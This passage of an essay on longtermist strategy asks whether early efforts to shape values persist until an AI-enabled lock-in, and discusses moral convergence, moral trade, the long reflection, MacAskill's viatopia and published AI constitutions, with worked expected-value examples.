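He suspects that attempts to change values or institutions face a higher rate than attempts to prevent extinction, because later generations can undo such changes, or make them themselves if we fail now. He doesn't estimate how much higher. In the Earth-bound version, influence that faces a rate of 1 in 1,000 is worth a thousandth as much as influence that faces a rate of 1 in a million, all else equal.

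Some influence can have a permanent effect without locking anything in. Tarsney gives the example of a society whose moral quality drifts at random, with equal chances of rising or falling. If someone raises it from 2 to 3 on some scale, its expected position is one step higher at every later date, even though it keeps drifting. The effect lasts only if nothing pulls the society back towards a fixed point, the way the environment did in the model of people and their AI assistants.

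### Lasting until a lock-in event

Tarsney keeps the rate constant for millions of years. But if advanced AI makes permanent institutions feasible, the rate could fall almost to zero once somebody sets one up, and the donor's influence would only have to last until then.

Suppose events cancel a person's early influence at a rate of 1% a year until a lock-in event. The influence survives until lock-in with probability e^(−0.01 × 20), or 82%, if that event is 20 years away, and e^(−0.01 × 200), or 14%, if it is 200 years away. The figures are invented, but they show why someone who expects AGI soon might worry less that later events will cancel their influence.

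The rate of nullifying events may not stay constant. If turbulence raised it to 10% a year for the last ten of the 20 years, the chance of lasting all 20 would fall from 82% to 33%. But uncertainty about the rate makes long survival more likely than an average rate would suggest. If the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1% a year, the chance of lasting 200 years is about 48%, whereas the average of the two rates, 0.55%, would give 33%. As Tarsney explains, the longer we go without a nullifying event, the more reason we have to think that such events are rare.

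What she influenced has to survive, and the people who bring about the lock-in also have to take notice of it. Her fund could be thriving in 20 years when a government that has never heard of it writes the constitution that an AGI will enforce.

Above all, the calculation leaves out whether her influence is good. Suppose her view of happy lives has a 60% chance of improving the locked-in future and a 40% chance of making it worse by the same amount. Her expected benefit is 20% of what it would be if she were certain to be right, and 16% after allowing for the chance that her influence fades. At even odds it is zero, however long her influence lasts. If she is more likely to be wrong than right, it would be better for her influence to fade. If there is no truth about population ethics and her own values don't settle the matter, it is unclear what the 60% is a probability of.

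### Would societies reach the same values anyway?

If different societies would all come to hold the same values, the donor's influence would fade fairly harmlessly. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider whether people would converge on good values and act on them. They assume that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the value that is possible. People might still reach that range if they aimed for it, just as engineers learned to build aircraft although very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies.

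Advanced AI gives some reason for optimism. Many moral disagreements are about facts, such as what would happen if a country legalised euthanasia, and AI could settle many of them. It could also find arguments that no human would think of, and let each person simulate millions of years of reflection from many starting points. MacAskill and Moorhouse found that a surprising number of people who read their drafts thought even a dictator would have a good chance of working out what was best and doing it.

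MacAskill and Moorhouse are more doubtful, because present agreement may not last. Almost everyone values health and wealth, which are useful for nearly any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want can both support a hospital. With far better technology, the first might design constantly blissful beings who want almost nothing, and the second would see little point in creating them. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to a walk. Two people who set off from the same spot in different directions are still close after ten metres, but they may be very far apart after 100 miles.

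Pressure may also explain much of past agreement. The Mormon church once treated polygamy as a defining practice, and the American government pushed it hard to stop. In 1890 the church's president reported a divine revelation against new plural marriages, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. If people conform partly to avoid conflict or to trade with their neighbours, their agreement could weaken once those reasons no longer apply.

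Moral progress gives only limited support for convergence, since we judge the past by values that the same history gave us. By other standards, that history looks less like progress. A total utilitarian, who wants the sum of happiness to be as large as possible, might regret that families have become smaller. If American women had kept having at least four children each, the country would have more than a billion people. Mistreated people also won many past reforms by organising and protesting. Chickens and people who will never exist can't do this, so the same process may not settle the donor's question.

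Even if people discovered what was best, they might not act on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the world's billionaires have about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, but give away only about $50 billion a year. This weakens the hopeful argument that very rich people run out of things to buy for themselves and turn to helping others. People in the future may also find limitless new ways to spend on themselves, such as owning galaxies.

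Their main argument against convergence applies whether or not moral realism is true. If it is true, the correct view may seem so alien to most people that they ignore it or avoid learning about it. If it is false, people who reflect have no single view to converge on, and the preferences humans share are too vague to provide one. Two people could both become classical utilitarians and still disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of mind to create.

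This argument relies heavily on only a narrow range of futures being nearly as good as the best one. If that range were wide, societies could disagree about these details and still do well.

### Trade between moral views

People may not need to agree on values. Suppose most people want a pleasant, recognisably human civilisation in the Milky Way, while a minority want to fill the universe with as much happiness as possible. The majority could keep the Milky Way and let the minority have the other galaxies. Each group would get close to the best outcome by its own standards. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this kind of moral trade is more likely than general agreement to lead to a very good future. AI could help by finding bargains and enforcing contracts between groups that don't trust each other.

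Trade could also reduce path-dependence. Two societies could reach the same bargain even if 10% of people held the minority view in one and 30% did in the other, so the accidents that produced those percentages would matter less.

Trade works poorly between groups that each want as much of everything as possible. If a group controls 1% of the galaxies and has nothing to offer the others, it will get about 1% of what it wants, and its early luck could matter for as long as the division lasts. Similar values don't necessarily help. Two people who want to devote the universe to different gods may have less to trade with each other than either has with someone who cares mainly about nature.

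Groups with different values can sometimes combine their aims. For example, people who value bliss and people who value wisdom could create beings with plenty of both. Other disputes look harder to resolve, such as the one *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* describes between people who want the future to stay recognisably human and people who hope that humanity will give way to a worthy successor. Both groups want to prevent an AI catastrophe, but they could disagree profoundly about what should follow. The discussion raises the possibility of a compromise between them.

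Bargaining can make things worse if people use threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless those who do care hand over resources. On moral views that give great weight to suffering, carrying out a few threats could cancel most of the good in the future. Trade also fails if a majority bans something that a minority values very highly, or if a small group holds all the power, because the best moral view may have no supporters in that group.

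Forethought reports that MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, below 1% of what it could be. Arguments like these have led him to raise his estimate to between 5% and 10%. The new estimate is a personal judgement about an extremely uncertain quantity, but it implies that he doesn't expect convergence or trade to come close to guaranteeing a good result.

### A long reflection before irreversible choices

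If societies won't reliably correct an early mistake, they could try to delay the choices that would make it permanent. This is the purpose of the long reflection, which MacAskill favours. MacAskill and Ord popularised the idea, according to Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*. A Global Priorities Institute research agenda, quoted in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), raises the possibility of such a period before deciding, for example, whether to settle other stars.

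In Ord's version, humanity first makes itself safe from existential catastrophe, then reflects, and only then sets out to fulfil its potential. He suggested the reflection might last centuries or more, and MacAskill once suggested perhaps a million years.

Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, objected that enforcing such a period would itself change society enormously. He argued, as quoted in the online discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, that many small choices about work, family and technology influence one another and, within a few decades, add up to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. To prevent all such changes, a world government would have to interfere in ordinary life far more than it would to prevent a nuclear war. People who grew up under that government might come to see a static world as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong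 consensus, any small group could keep it going, perhaps forever.

The consensus rule could delay the end of the reflection even if nobody wanted to reflect forever. Suppose 20 groups must all agree to end it, and each has an independent 90% chance of being ready at each review. The chance that they all agree at any given review is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If even one group never wants to stop, the chance is zero.

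One participant in the discussion replied that the world could allow many costly changes as long as it kept searching for the truth and ruled out changes that nobody could reverse even in principle. Hanson answered that whether a change is reversible depends on how much cost and coordination we would accept. If there is no limit, perhaps only extinction is irreversible. So an authority would have to decide how much cost is too much, and its decision could influence what people later value.

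Another difficulty is that AGI might arrive long before a reflection lasting centuries reached any conclusions, as participants in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* pointed out. People also have strong personal reasons not to wait. One participant doubted that anyone could forbid treatments extending life beyond 120 years while philosophers spent thousands of years deciding whether ageing should end. But another thought a pause lasting decades on the most powerful AI was possible, especially after a disaster, and a third noted that societies changed very slowly for most of human history.

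Making the world safe may also require the decisions that people are supposed to postpone. The reference entry *Long reflection* cites Stocker and Hanson for this criticism and adds that reducing existential risk often conflicts with keeping moral options open. Safety and reflection may therefore not divide into two successive stages. For example, creating a world government strong enough to prevent every engineered pandemic would settle much of the question of who should hold power before the reflection began.

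*The Long (Self-)Correction* proposes a related idea, that humans need to correct their own flaws before they build powerful AI. These flaws include the lack of a workable moral theory, poor long-term strategy, and overconfidence about both. The paper accepts that the process might fail. This version doesn't assume that people can already reflect well, but it gives even less idea of when they would be ready to stop correcting themselves.

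### Entrenching rules that keep options open

MacAskill's "lock-in paradox" is that people may have to make some institutions permanent to stop something worse from becoming permanent. This suggests a more limited approach, in which a society could entrench a few rules and leave everything else open. The problems with moral trade suggest some candidates, such as bans on carrying out threats and on seizing world power, and a guarantee that majorities won't forbid what minorities most value.

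Even these rules would favour some values over others. A ban on seizing power rules out the future that a fanatic wants. A guarantee for minorities has to specify which activities are too harmful to protect, and people with different moral views will disagree about which ones are. MacAskill and Moorhouse aren't sure that groups would agree on a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would be stable. MacAskill also warns in his Forethought essay that the world might commit itself only to minimal moral norms that then lead inevitably to much more extensive lock-in.

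MacAskill's work in 2026 develops the idea of keeping options open. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) says that almost nobody has offered a positive vision of what should come after superintelligent AI. MacAskill uses "viatopia" to mean a society that is in a good position to reach an excellent future, whatever that turns out to be. It would have very little existential risk, room for many moral views and thoughtful ways of making major decisions. In an interview with Robert Wiblin in February 2026, he argued against aiming for a specific utopia, because locking in today's best guesses could also lock in errors that we can't yet see. The donor could follow this advice without a view on happy lives, for example by funding work to prevent any one group from taking over the world.

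Viatopia is less restrictive than a long reflection, since people could keep changing their lives and technologies while they argued about values. Somebody would still have to keep existential risk low, but Hanson himself thinks preventing a few specific catastrophes takes far less coordination than preventing every change that is hard to reverse.

AI developers already write values into systems that millions of people use. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, reports that only Anthropic and OpenAI publish stand-alone documents that specify values for use in training, which it calls AI constitutions. These documents have final authority over other instructions and are mostly meant to shape a model's character rather than to judge its answers one by one. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss Anthropic's constitution in *Scaling Laws*. It is 20,000 words long and plays a direct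 role in training the company's model, Claude. Joe Carlsmith, who doubted that idealised selves have much authority over actual people, is one of its principal authors.

Unlike the permanent constitution that an AGI might enforce, these constitutions can be rewritten each time a developer trains a new model, so today's text may have little direct influence in ten years. It could have a longer indirect influence if people come to share the values of the systems they consult, or if one generation of AI helps write the constitution for the next. A clause requiring the developer to revise the document wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because the people revising it might already have absorbed the old version's values.

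### Promoting values before others do

The donor might worry that if she waits, people with worse values will win. As MacAskill explains in his Forethought essay, having power in the future helps people protect whatever they value. It might even seem reckless not to entrench good values, since fascists could take over later. But a fascist could use the same argument to entrench fascism against liberals. Because the argument gives everyone a reason to hurry, it can lead to a race that most of them would rather avoid.

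MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a version of this argument in which people should seek as much personal power as they can, because almost nobody else will come to share their values. They imagine someone who has a billionth of the world's power and increases it a hundredfold. If no one else's values converge with hers, the future gains about a millionth of the value it would have if she controlled everything.

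They compare this with a world in which many humans, aliens and AI systems would converge under good conditions. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving in that world, and a future in which it survives is worth 10% of the best possible. Raising the chance of survival by 1 in 100,000 then also gains one millionth of the value of the best possible future. They think a person who devoted her life to the problem could gain more than this, so they recommend acting mainly as if convergence were possible.

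The comparison is closer than this conclusion suggests. If 100,000 people each raised the chance of survival by one in 100,000, they would together raise it by 100 percentage points, when only 20 are available. So only a small number of people could have an effect that large. The argument also depends on how likely convergence is, which MacAskill and Moorhouse don't settle. MacAskill's further reason, which others may not share, is that he expects to care more about what happens to the whole cosmos if convergence is possible than if it isn't.

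Moral trade is an alternative to a race. Suppose the donor plans to spend $10 million promoting the view that happy lives are good to create, and a rival plans to spend the same amount arguing that they aren't. If the campaigns would cancel out, both donors would do better to drop them and spend the $20 million on something they both value, such as treating painful diseases. Each would need a way to check that the other wasn't still campaigning in secret. If one campaign were much more persuasive, its donor would want something extra for dropping it.

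When no such bargain is available, the donor has to compare what she could learn by waiting with the risk of losing her opportunity to influence the outcome. Suppose that if she acts now, she has a 60% chance of backing the better view, and that backing the worse one does as much harm as backing the better one does good. Her expected benefit is 20% of the maximum, leaving aside any fading of her influence. If ten more years of study would raise her chance of choosing correctly to 75%, the expected benefit would rise to 50%, provided she could still make a difference. Waiting is better unless the chance that lock-in comes first is above 60%. But if the ten years would raise her chance only to 62%, she should wait only if the chance of an earlier lock-in is below about 17%.
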